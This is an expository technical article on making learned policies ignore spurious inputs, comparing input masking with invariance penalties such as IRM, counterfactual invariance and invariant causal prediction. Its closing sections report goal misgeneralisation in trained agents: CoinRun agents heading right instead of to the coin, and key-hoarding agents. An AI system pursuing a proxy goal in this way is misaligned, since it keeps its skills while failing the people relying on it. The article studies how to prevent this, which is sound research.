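# Input removal and invariance penalties as ways to make a policy ignore spurious features

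## What it means for a policy to ignore an input

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to an action. Training adjusts the rule until its actions score well on recorded or simulated experience. The policy may depend on anything in its observations that helped it score well, including features that will mislead it in deployment. Engineers have two broad remedies. Input removal means building the model so that no path leads from the misleading input to the output. An invariance penalty keeps the input but adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, to discourage the policy from relying on relations that differ between settings. The two remedies require different knowledge and give the policy different properties, and writers call several of those properties "invariant".

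### A controller with eight extra signals

The cart-pole task is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and reward. A controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, using four inputs, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds eight inputs that reveal the best action during training but become pure noise at test time. A controller trained on all twelve inputs lost about 96 per cent of its return (the total reward in an episode) when the extra inputs became noise.

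The four physical readings are core inputs because they affect the right action through a mechanism we expect to stay the same, here the mechanics of a falling pole. The eight signals are spurious features because their link with the right action holds in training but need not hold in deployment. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. This definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation. In training, the eight signals may well be the better guide, since the controller can use them without learning the mechanics.

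Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can classify most of them correctly by the background. Suppose 80 per cent of the cows in one collection stand on pasture, and 90 per cent do in a collection from another country. Each collection is an environment, meaning a set of data or a setting in which the spurious link has a particular strength. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, also count hospitals, recording devices and periods of data collection as environments. Their example is a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 88 per cent accuracy at its original hospital and 62 per cent at a partner hospital. The model relied on the day of the week, which tracked the severity of cases only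 under the original hospital's weekend triage.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all environments and picks the model with the lowest average error. If $R^e(f)$ is the expected error of model $f$ in environment $e$, and each environment supplies the same amount of data, ERM minimises the sum $\sum_e R^e(f)$. (For a controller, low reward corresponds to high error.) Once the two cow collections are pooled, the data no longer show that the link between cows and grass was weaker in one than in the other, and that difference was the evidence that the link is unstable.

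An out-of-distribution test measures a model on data that differ systematically from its training data, such as the cart-pole task with noise in the eight extra slots. Arjovsky and colleagues set a stricter standard, the model's highest error in any environment that might arise, $\max_e R^e(f)$.

### The two remedies written down

Split the controller's observation into two parts, $s = (s_{\text{core}}, s_{\text{spur}})$. An ordinary policy chooses its action $a$ from both, which one writes as $\pi(a \mid s_{\text{core}}, s_{\text{spur}})$. Input removal replaces this with

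$$\pi(a \mid s_{\text{core}}).$$

da Costa Cunha and colleagues do it with a fixed mask. They apply the same mask to the value function, the forecast of future reward that steers training. No setting of the weights can restore the missing path, so the policy cannot exploit the shortcut however much reward the shortcut would bring.

A penalty changes the training objective and leaves the inputs alone:

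$$\sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda\, D(f).$$

Here $D(f)$ measures disagreement between environments and $\lambda$ sets its weight, so at $\lambda = 0$ the objective reduces to ERM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses the measure with the simplest formula, the variance of the errors across environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the best-known method of this kind, instead measures how far one shared classifier falls short of the best classifier for each environment.

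*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two environments with a binary label and two binary inputs. The core input agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in both environments. The spurious input agrees with it 80 per cent of the time in one and 90 per cent in the other. A rule that copies the spurious input has errors of 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to 0.30 with a variance of 0.0025. A rule that copies the core input has an error of 0.25 in each environment, which sums to 0.50 with zero variance. ERM therefore selects the spurious rule, but adding a variance penalty weighted by $\lambda$ reverses the choice once $\lambda$ exceeds 80.

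Training error goes up as a result, and the designer accepts this to reduce error in deployment. If the spurious input later agrees with the label only 10 per cent of the time, the rule that copies it is wrong in 90 per cent of cases, while the core rule is still wrong in 25 per cent. But a finite $\lambda$ only penalizes reliance on the spurious input and does not rule it out. At $\lambda = 50$, the spurious rule would still have the lower penalized loss.

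### Three meanings of "invariant"

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) defines an invariance requirement as a requirement that a model's behaviour or performance stay stable under a stated set of changes. This definition is useful because it requires people to specify both what must stay stable and under which changes. Much confusion about spurious features comes from leaving one of these unspecified.

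*Functional invariance* means that the output does not change when a nuisance input $z$ (one that ought not to influence the output) changes and the remaining inputs $x$ stay fixed:

$$f(x, z) = f(x, z') \quad \text{for all } x, z, z'.$$

Functional invariance is a property of the function alone. Removing $z$ guarantees it, because $f$ no longer takes $z$ as an input. An engineer can check for it by swapping values of $z$ and seeing whether the output changes, and *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) automates this kind of check. Vlontzos and colleagues use swaps to diagnose finished models, but note that substituting a value is not an intervention on the process that generated the data.

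Defining an intervention requires a causal diagram, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to a direct effect. A variable normally takes its value from its causes, plus chance. Someone who intervenes on it overrides those causes and sets the value directly, as an experimenter does in a randomised trial. The change then affects the variable's descendants, which are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

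*Counterfactual invariance* means that the output does not change when the nuisance changes in the world and all its effects follow. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write $X(z)$ for the inputs that would have occurred had the nuisance been $z$, with all else left as it was, and require

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

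One example in the paper is a model that predicts star ratings from film reviews and should not depend on genre. Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a review changes only a name. If the film had been a romance instead of a comedy, the reviewer would have written many other words differently too. Counterfactual invariance requires the predicted rating to stay the same under all of those changes.

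*Stable performance* means that average error or reward stays about the same across environments, though outputs on individual cases may still change. Performance can also be stable but poor. For example, a controller that pushes at random performs equally badly whatever the eight signals contain.

A diagram in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) shows how the three differ. An insurer wants to predict accidents, $Y$. Unrecorded aggressive driving, $U$, causes both accidents and a preference for red cars, $X$. Members of a certain racial group, $Z$, are more likely to drive red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

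$$Z \rightarrow X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$$

If an insurer leaves out $Z$ and predicts from $X$ alone, the premium is functionally invariant to $Z$. The premium still depends on group membership, because membership affects the choice of car.

The same diagram can apply to a controller, where the effect on performance is easy to calculate. Suppose an angle sensor reports $X = U + Z$, where $U$ is the pole's true angle and $Z$ is an offset that drifts with temperature, and the correct push $Y$ equals $U$. Let $U$ and $Z$ be independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. If a designer regards temperature as a distraction and withholds $Z$, the best linear rule is $X/2$, with a mean squared error of 0.5.

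Functional invariance holds because $Z$ does not appear in the rule. But if the offset rises by 2 while the pole stays still, the output rises by 1, so counterfactual invariance fails. In a deployment where the offset has variance 9, the error rises to 2.5, so stable performance also fails.

The rule $X - Z$, which uses the withheld input, recovers $U$ exactly, so its error is zero in both environments and its output does not change when the offset drifts. Yet it lacks functional invariance, because changing $Z$ with $X$ held fixed changes the output. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about the insurer. In a linear version of their model, a regression on both $X$ and $Z$ amounts to a regression on aggressiveness itself, and the regression without $Z$ treats the group unfairly.

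Removal makes a policy counterfactually invariant when none of the remaining inputs is a descendant of the nuisance. The cart-pole task meets this condition because, once the policy ignores the eight signals, they don't affect the cart or the pole, and the physical readings would be the same whatever the signals contained. For discrete variables, the condition is also close to necessary. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that in almost all causal models, only functions of non-descendants are counterfactually invariant. The rule $X - Z$ is an exception only because the two effects of the offset cancel exactly.

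Stable performance also requires the relation between the remaining inputs and the right answer to hold in the new environment. Even counterfactual invariance does not guarantee this by itself. Veitch and colleagues have to add assumptions about how the environments differ, because an unrecorded common cause can change how the label relates to inputs that the nuisance does not affect.

### What each remedy must be given

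To remove a spurious input, a designer must know which input it is, and it must be separate from the other inputs. The cart-pole experiment meets both requirements because the experimenters added the signals as separate inputs. A designer who knows which input to remove needs data from only one environment.

Outside such experiments, the spurious feature often has no separate input slot. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes an input as a mixture, $x = g(a_{\text{inv}}, a_{\text{sp}})$, of invariant and spurious features. In the Waterbirds benchmark, where a classifier must tell water birds from land birds, the bird's shape and the background are in the same image, so deleting a column of the data can't remove the background. The images alone also don't show which of the two features is spurious.

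*GRIT* (2025) partly avoids this problem with a method that does not need a separate slot for the spurious feature. The method takes pairs of examples that should receive the same answer, uses their differences to estimate the directions in which the spurious feature varies, and projects those directions out before fitting the classifier. The designer has to choose the pairs, which takes much the same knowledge of what should not matter.

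With an environment-based penalty, the designer doesn't have to name the spurious feature, but the data must be sorted into several environments between which the spurious link differs. The example from Lin and colleagues shows why the sorting matters. When their two environments are pooled in equal parts, the first input, which is core, agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time, and the second, which is spurious, agrees 85 per cent of the time. In another possible world, the roles are reversed. The second input is core and agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time in both environments, while the first is spurious and agrees 80 per cent of the time in one and 70 per cent in the other. Every combination of inputs and label has the same frequency in the pooled data from both worlds, so no algorithm can determine from those data which input is core. If the environments are labelled,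 the core input can be identified because its agreement with the label stays constant. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, without environment labels or some further assumption, the data do not determine which features are invariant.

Methods that infer the environments need such an assumption. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) uses a reference model to split the data, and the resulting groups differ most sharply when that model relies only on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues tested the method on coloured handwritten digits. Test accuracy was 67.2 per cent when shape was the core feature and colour the spurious one, but 17.8 per cent when the roles were swapped. This seems to me decisive evidence that inferred environments can't replace recorded ones without an added assumption.

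Labels alone are not enough if the environments are too much alike, because the penalty cannot detect a spurious link that is the same in every environment. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) requires the environments to differ in such a way that leaving out a true predictor breaks the invariance and adding a spurious one introduces an association that varies. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers a model in which the spurious features shift with the label. If those features can vary in $d-k$ independent directions, it gives a sufficient condition that requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. Eight signals that vary independently would require at least nine environments under this condition, but the cart-pole experiment has four training domains. Fewer can suffice when the signals vary together, as eight encodings of one best action might.

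Some penalties need only a single environment, but they require other information. Veitch and colleagues penalise statistical dependence between the model's output and the nuisance, so their training data must include a measurement of the nuisance or a stand-in for it. They also need to know whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs, because the two cases require different penalties. Even reducing such a penalty to zero does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a yes-or-no output, no set of independence conditions bounds how often an intervention on the nuisance would change the answer.

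## What can be proved when an input is removed

Input removal comes with a guarantee that takes only a few lines to prove. Write the observation as $(c, z)$, where $c$ holds the core inputs and $z$ is the removed input. The network receives only $c$, so some function $g$ satisfies

$$\pi(a \mid c, z) = g(a \mid c) \quad \text{for all } a, c, z.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $z$. For any two values $z$ and $z'$, therefore,

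$$\pi(a \mid c, z) = g(a \mid c) = \pi(a \mid c, z').$$

Each action has the same probability whatever value the removed input $z$ takes. This property is called functional invariance, and it follows from the network's wiring alone. The training data, loss and optimiser determine which $g$ the network learns, but every possible $g$ has the property, even if the weights are random. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues can therefore describe their masked cart-pole controller as ignoring the extra signals by construction. If the policy has a memory, $c$ must stand for the whole history of core inputs, and the designer has to mask $z$ at every step, because otherwise an earlier value of $z$ could affect a later action through the memory.

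The proof holds $c$ fixed, but in the world a change in $z$ may alter $c$, as the drifting temperature offset altered the angle reading. The proof also doesn't show that the actions are good, since a controller that always pushes left satisfies it. Nor does it cover changes in the core mechanism. A longer pole changes the right push at a given angle, and masking the extra signals doesn't help with that. Stronger guarantees require assumptions about the world as well as the network.

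### Searching for a stable relation

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, supply such an assumption for prediction. A target $Y$ depends on a set $S^*$ of inputs, and in the linear case environment $e$ obeys

$$Y^e = \mu + \sum_{k \in S^*} \gamma_k X_k^e + \varepsilon^e.$$

The inputs may have any distribution, but the coefficients and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the inputs in $S^*$. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this condition if no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its causes, and the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$.

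A rule that predicts $\mu + \sum_{k \in S^*} \gamma_k X_k$ has error exactly $\varepsilon^e$, so its mean squared error equals the noise variance, which is the same in every environment however far the inputs shift. This guarantee assumes that the mechanism producing $Y$ stays the same, an assumption that the proof for a masked network does not use.

A designer who does not know $S^*$ can search for it with a method now called invariant causal prediction. For every subset $S$ of the inputs, the method tests whether the relation between $S$ and $Y$ is the same in all environments. One version fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether its residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. The output is the set of inputs common to all the subsets that pass:

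$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

Suppose each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$. The true set $S^*$ is one of the subsets tested. Whenever it passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it, so

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge P(S^* \text{ not rejected}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The method runs $2^p$ tests for $p$ inputs, but it needs no correction for multiple testing because the proof requires only one of them to give the correct result.

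The method is so cautious that it identifies no cause in the two environments Lin and colleagues describe, even with unlimited data, if the label is equally common in both. The core input passes on its own because it matches the label 75 per cent of the time in both environments. The spurious input fails because its agreement with the label varies, and the pair fails as well. But the empty subset also passes, since with no inputs the test only compares how common the label is in each environment. The intersection of the passing subsets is therefore empty.

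Another difference between the environments would fix this. Suppose the core input equalled 1 for 50 per cent of cases in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. Positive labels would then make up 50 per cent of the first and 70 per cent of the second, so the empty subset would fail and the method would return the core input. With a single environment, the empty subset always passes, so the method returns no inputs.

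### Policies that act over many steps

A policy's actions change what it observes later, so inputs that are enough to predict one outcome may not be enough for control. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, work out which inputs are needed for control. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated decisions in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In a block MDP, the agent sees an observation instead of the state, but each observation can come from only one state. The paper's environments share their states, dynamics and rewards but differ in how a state appears to the agent.

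Let $S$ be the set of variables on which the reward directly depends, together with all their causal ancestors (their causes, the causes of those causes, and so on). Zhang and colleagues prove that $S$ is a sufficient state in every environment, meaning that if two observations agree on $S$, then for every action they have the same expected reward and the same distribution over the next values of $S$. Besides the block structure, the theorem assumes that the components of the next observation are independent of each other given the current observation, and that each environment corresponds to an intervention on a single observed variable.

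$S$ contains the causes of all its own members, so its next values depend only on its present values and the action. If a policy reads only $S$, two episodes that start from the same values of $S$ have the same distribution of actions and rewards at every step, so the total return cannot depend on the removed inputs. Under these assumptions, the one-step guarantee extends to a policy running in a closed loop, and the best policy needs none of the removed inputs.

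Zhang and colleagues note that the reward in the cart-pole task depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. The two velocities are also ancestors of the reward because they determine the next position and angle. A designer who kept only the inputs in the reward formula would delete the velocities, and the controller could not tell a falling pole from one swinging back up through the same angle.

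A learned representation will usually capture $S$ only approximately, and a second theorem bounds the cost. Let $J_R$ be the largest error in the predicted reward for one step and $J_D$ the largest error in the predicted next state. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, by which each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward, and let $L$ limit how steeply a policy's value can vary with the representation. The error in the predicted return is then at most

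$$\frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1 - \gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 per step allows an error of 1 in the return, even with perfect prediction of the next state. $J_R$ and $J_D$ are maxima over all possible observations, including those never seen in training, so a low average error on training data does not establish the bound.

### When some causes are hidden

Removing an unstable input is not always worthwhile. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies contextual bandits, which are single-step decision problems. The agent sees a context $X$, picks an action $A$ and receives a reward $R$. The distribution of $X$ and of hidden variables $U$ may differ between environments, but the mechanism that produces $R$ from $X$, $U$ and $A$ stays the same.

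If there are no hidden variables, the expected reward of an action in a given context is the same in every environment, and so is the best action for that context. With enough data, ordinary training on the pooled environments will find that action, so invariance adds nothing.

The proof assumes that every combination of inputs can occur in every environment. This is why it is not contradicted by the cart-pole controller with eight extra signals, which observed the full physical state and still failed. When the signals reveal the best action, a state seldom or never appears with a misleading signal in training, so the data do not determine what to do when such a pair appears in deployment. Removing the signals makes up for those missing combinations.

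Hidden causes create a different problem, which we can illustrate by adding simple coefficients to one of the paper's examples. Let $X_1 = \gamma_e U + \text{noise}$, where $\gamma_e$ now denotes a coefficient that varies by environment. The mean reward is $X_2 + U$ for action 0 and $-(X_2 + U)$ for action 1. The policy takes $X_1$ and $X_2$ as inputs, but not $U$. Let $U$, $X_2$ and the noise be independent standard normal variables.

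If $\gamma_e = 1$ in training, the best estimate of $U$ is $X_1/2$, and a policy trained on both inputs picks action 0 whenever $X_2 + X_1/2$ is positive. A policy restricted to $X_2$ picks action 0 whenever $X_2$ is positive. Their average rewards are as follows.

| Environment | Policy using $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Policy using $X_2$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma_e = 1$ (training) | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| $\gamma_e = 0.9$ | 0.96 | 0.80 |
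| $X_1$ replaced by unrelated noise of the same variance | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| $\gamma_e = -1$ | 0.33 | 0.80 |

A policy that could observe $U$ would earn 1.13 in all four environments and would not need $X_1$. The input $X_1$ is useful to a policy that cannot observe $U$, and unstable, only because it is a proxy for $U$.

The paper calls a set of inputs invariant if, under a policy that uses only those inputs, the reward has the same relation to them in every environment. Here the set containing only $X_2$ is invariant. Among policies restricted to invariant sets, the one with the highest training reward earns at least as much in every environment, including unseen ones, as any policy that always takes the same action.

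A stronger result is that no policy of any kind has a better worst case than the restricted policy. For this to hold, every hidden variable must affect the reward directly, and each environment must have a counterpart that has the same distribution of contexts but whose unstable inputs carry no information about the hidden variables. The third row of the table is such a counterpart to the training environment. No policy can average more than 0.80 there, so the restricted policy has the best possible worst case.

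Whether to remove the input depends largely on whether that environment can arise. If $\gamma_e$ never left the range from 0.9 to 1, the policy that uses $X_1$ would get more reward in every environment, and removing the input would be a mistake. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023) make this point with a similar example in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. A designer who removes an unstable input gives up reward in familiar conditions to protect against unfamiliar ones, and the theorem does not establish how likely those are.

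The 2023 paper also weakens the requirement itself. To choose well, a policy needs a stable comparison between actions, and the reward may otherwise shift. In the paper's main example, $T = 1$ means that a person receives a treatment, $T = 0$ means that they do not, and the outcome is

$$Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + \text{noise}, \qquad e \in \{1, -1\}.$$

The term $2e$ alone moves the outcome by 4 between environments, so no set of observed inputs has a stable relation with $Y$. But treatment adds $1 + X$ to the outcome in both environments, so treating everyone with $X > -1$ is right in both. On a sample from this model, a test of full invariance gave a p-value of 0.01, which would ordinarily lead to rejection, while the test of the weaker condition gave 0.64.

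The weaker condition is called effect-invariance. A set $S$ of inputs has it if the average effect of each treatment $t$, relative to a baseline treatment $t_0$,

$$\tau_e^S(x, t) = \mathbb{E}^e[Y \mid X^S = x,\, t] - \mathbb{E}^e[Y \mid X^S = x,\, t_0],$$

is the same function in every environment $e$. The expectations refer to policies that always give $t$ or always give $t_0$. Both of the earlier guarantees then carry over in a modified form. The best effect-invariant policy does at least as well in the test environment as any fixed treatment. If some possible environment offers no benefit from the unstable inputs, the policy also has the best worst-case gain over always giving the baseline. Any set that is effect-invariant in training must remain so in deployment, however, and the training data can't test that.

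### What a counterfactually invariant predictor may use

The results so far start from the target and concern which inputs have a stable relation with it. Veitch and colleagues start from the nuisance $Z$. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if changing $Z$ would not change its output. They prove that, for a discrete $Z$, the input has a part, written $X_Z^{\perp}$, such that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on that part. Informally, $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the part of the input that $Z$ does not influence.

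This rule can exclude useful information. Suppose a model predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and the designer wants its output not to depend on the review's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write more detailed reviews, and readers may find the added detail helpful. The detail then causes some of the votes, and it might predict them well on every website. A counterfactually invariant predictor still cannot use the detail, because sentiment influences how much of it a review contains.

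The two approaches can therefore remove different inputs. If the nuisance affects an input that in turn affects the target, the rule for block MDPs would keep that input because it is a causal ancestor of the target, while counterfactual invariance forbids using it. A designer has to decide whether the aim is good performance or independence from the nuisance.

Veitch and colleagues consider new domains that have the same causal structure and mix of labels as the training domain and differ only in the non-causal association between $Z$ and the label. If the label causes the input, as when a reviewer writes text to explain a star rating, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training error also has the lowest error of any such predictor in the new domain.

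If the input causes the label, the result requires further assumptions. The association between $Z$ and the label must be purely spurious, meaning that $X_Z^{\perp}$ is enough to predict the label once $Z$ is known. The association must also come either from selection of the data alone or from a hidden common cause alone. If it comes from a hidden common cause, that cause and $X_Z^{\perp}$ must contribute additively to the label.

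Even then, the theorem compares only counterfactually invariant predictors with one another. A predictor outside that class may have a better worst case because it can use information that invariant predictors cannot. This advantage disappears if that information does not help predict the label once $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ are known, and if each value of $Z$ in the data appears with more than one label.

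### The list of inputs as the weak point

All these stronger guarantees depend on a correct list. If the list is wrong, the proof for a masked network still holds, but it only establishes that the masked inputs cannot affect the policy. The policy can still use any spurious input that the designer mistook for a core one, and it loses any core input that the designer removed.

When nobody planted the spurious inputs, a statistical search may be needed to decide which inputs to remove. Invariant causal prediction limits the risk of including a non-cause, but does so by leaving out many real causes. In *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, Li and Goeman (2024) simulated ten inputs, eight of them direct causes of the target, in eleven environments with 50 samples each. With the weakest interventions they tried and $\alpha = 0.05$, the method found 1.37 causes on average, so a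 controller limited to those inputs would lack most of what it needed.

Relaxing the guarantee recovers more causes but allows more errors. In Li and Goeman's example from the same kind of simulation, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the original method found only input 4. Their alternative limits the expected share of non-causes in the list to 20 per cent. One list it produced was $\{2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10\}$, in which inputs 2 and 6 are not causes. They also derive lower bounds on the number of causes in a set. In this example, they could conclude with 80 per cent confidence that at least three of the inputs 1, 4, 6 and 9 were causes. This helps a scientist plan further experiments, but it doesn't identify which three are causes, as someone building a mask would need.

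The search also assumes that the environments don't alter the mechanism of the target itself. If they do, the test may reject every subset, including the true one. Peters and colleagues then return the empty set, whereas Li and Goeman by convention return every input. A policy built on the first result would use no inputs, and one built on the second would use all of them, so it is more sensible to question the assumption than to follow either result.

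The number of subsets also limits exhaustive search in practice. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) puts the limit at about 30 variables, which have roughly a billion subsets. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) uses optimisation to find an invariant set, but recovering all the causes still generally requires further assumptions that may be restrictive.

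The cautious answer is also not always a safe set of inputs for a policy. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) points out that the intersection returned by invariant causal prediction need not be invariant. Suppose a thermostat setting determines a room's temperature, which determines how fast ice melts, and the environments differ in the setting. The setting alone passes the test, and so does the temperature alone. These two sets have no member in common, so the method returns the empty set, which is not invariant because the melting rate differs between environments when one conditions on nothing.

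For policies, Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore skip the intersection and choose the subsets with the highest estimated reward among those that pass the invariance test. If an earlier policy used an unstable input to choose the actions in the data, those actions can make the reward vary between environments even when the subset being tested is invariant. To correct for this, they resample the records before testing, giving more weight to actions that a policy restricted to the subset would have been likely to take.

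The $1 - \alpha$ guarantee for the intersection does not cover this choice. If the test fails to reject a subset that contains a spurious input, that subset is likely to have a high estimated reward because the spurious input predicts well in training. More data make this error less likely. In a simulation with one invariant set, the test accepted the other sets less and less often as the sample grew from 1,000 to 81,000.

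The paper also tests the method on records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies with genetic and other factors. The task is to choose a low, medium or high dose. The patients came from 21 research groups. The experimenters sorted these groups into four clusters that roughly match continents, then trained on three clusters and tested on the fourth. With the original data, the invariant policies did about as well as policies that ignored the environments.

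The experimenters then hid two genetic factors and added an input that depended on them with a different strength in each cluster. In most test clusters, the search now outperformed the policies that ignored the environments. It also nearly matched a version in which the planted input was excluded in advance. When the third cluster was the test environment, the search failed to exclude the planted input, possibly because that input's relation with the reward varied too little among the other three clusters for the search to detect.

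## How a policy restricted to causal inputs can still fail

A policy can fail in deployment even when the designer's list of inputs is correct. One of the remaining inputs may carry the influence of the removed input. Training may also give the causal inputs the wrong weights because it covers too few situations to separate their effects.

### The removed input leaks through the others

Withholding the temperature offset kept the cart-pole controller from correcting its angle reading. More generally, suppose a policy needs to know $C$ but receives the reading

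$$X = C + kZ,$$

where $Z$ is the withheld nuisance. A policy that copies the reading shifts its action by $k$ for each unit of $Z$, whereas one that also receives $Z$ can subtract $kZ$.

Training on $X$ alone reduces the leak only by making the policy less responsive to everything. Suppose $X = C + kZ$, where $C$ is the right action and $C$ and $Z$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The best linear rule multiplies $X$ by $1/(1+k^2)$, so its output shifts by $k/(1+k^2)$ per unit of $Z$. That shift peaks at 0.5 when $k = 1$. At $k = 3$ it falls to 0.3, but the rule then gives $X$ a weight of 0.1 and has a mean squared error of 0.9, compared with 1 for a rule that always outputs zero.

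Giving $Z$ back to the policy is risky if $Z$ also predicts the right action in training. Suppose the sensor adds noise of variance 0.1 and $Z$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $C$ in the training data. The best linear rule on both inputs is then approximately

$$0.66\,(X - kZ) + 0.31\,Z.$$

The first term corrects the reading and the second uses $Z$ as a shortcut. This rule has an error of 0.066 in training, which rises to 0.26 if $Z$ and $C$ become independent. An engineer who knows $k$ can avoid the problem by computing $X - kZ$ outside the policy and giving the policy only the corrected reading. The best rule on that reading has an error of 0.091 in both settings.

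Correcting the inputs doesn't help if the nuisance has also distorted the training target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to select patients for extra care. The algorithm excludes race but predicts medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the score for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Removing this health gap in a simulation raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The remedy is to change the target. When the researchers trained their own models without race, the highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black if the model predicted costs and 26.7 per cent Black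 if it predicted chronic conditions.

### Causal inputs that move together

Now let the right action be $X_1 + X_2$, where both inputs are causes, with mean zero and variance 1. Nothing leaks, and a correct list includes both. If their correlation is $\rho$, the rule $2X_1$ has the error

$$E[(X_1 + X_2 - 2X_1)^2] = E[(X_2 - X_1)^2] = 2(1 - \rho).$$

With a training correlation of 0.999, the error is 0.002, about 0.05 per cent of the variance of the right action. Once the inputs are independent, the error is 2, which is then equal to the variance of the right action, so the rule does no better than always outputting zero.

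$X_1 + X_2$ fits the training data only slightly better than $2X_1$, and a network may first learn something close to $2X_1$. Suppose it receives $X_2$ on a scale ten times smaller, much as a small object takes up few pixels in an image. Gradient descent from zero weights quickly reaches about $1.98X_1 + 0.02X_2$. Further improvement depends on the small differences between the two inputs and is about 50,000 times slower, so training would normally stop long before the network learned $X_1 + X_2$.

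Removing either input would be a mistake here. It helps instead to include training cases in which the inputs vary independently. If they did so in just 2 per cent of cases, the average training error of $2X_1$ would be 0.042 instead of 0.002, which would push training away from that rule much more strongly.

Agents trained on the video game CoinRun show the same pattern. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is its only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent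 keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that heads right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so the success rate alone is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests the difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

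The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses this example and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, but the behaviour in one of the original experiments fits the rule "move right" better. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, so that an agent could walk past the place where the coin used to be. Agents that reached the wall continued through it in all 114 trials.

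It is hard to see which input a designer could have removed. The agent needs to see the terrain to jump, and it needs no other information to move right. But changing the training levels worked well. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of them, the agents went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in the level. A maze version of the task, in which the agent had to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, needed more variety. The agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

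Another of Langosco and colleagues' tasks is closer to the example with two causes. An agent collects keys, uses each one to open a chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Keys are a true cause of reward, but their value depends on how many chests are left. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. The agent gave keys too much weight even though both keys and chests belong on any correct list of inputs.

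### How many separating cases training needs

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why a few separating cases may not be enough. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the true one. If a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If training stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this one.

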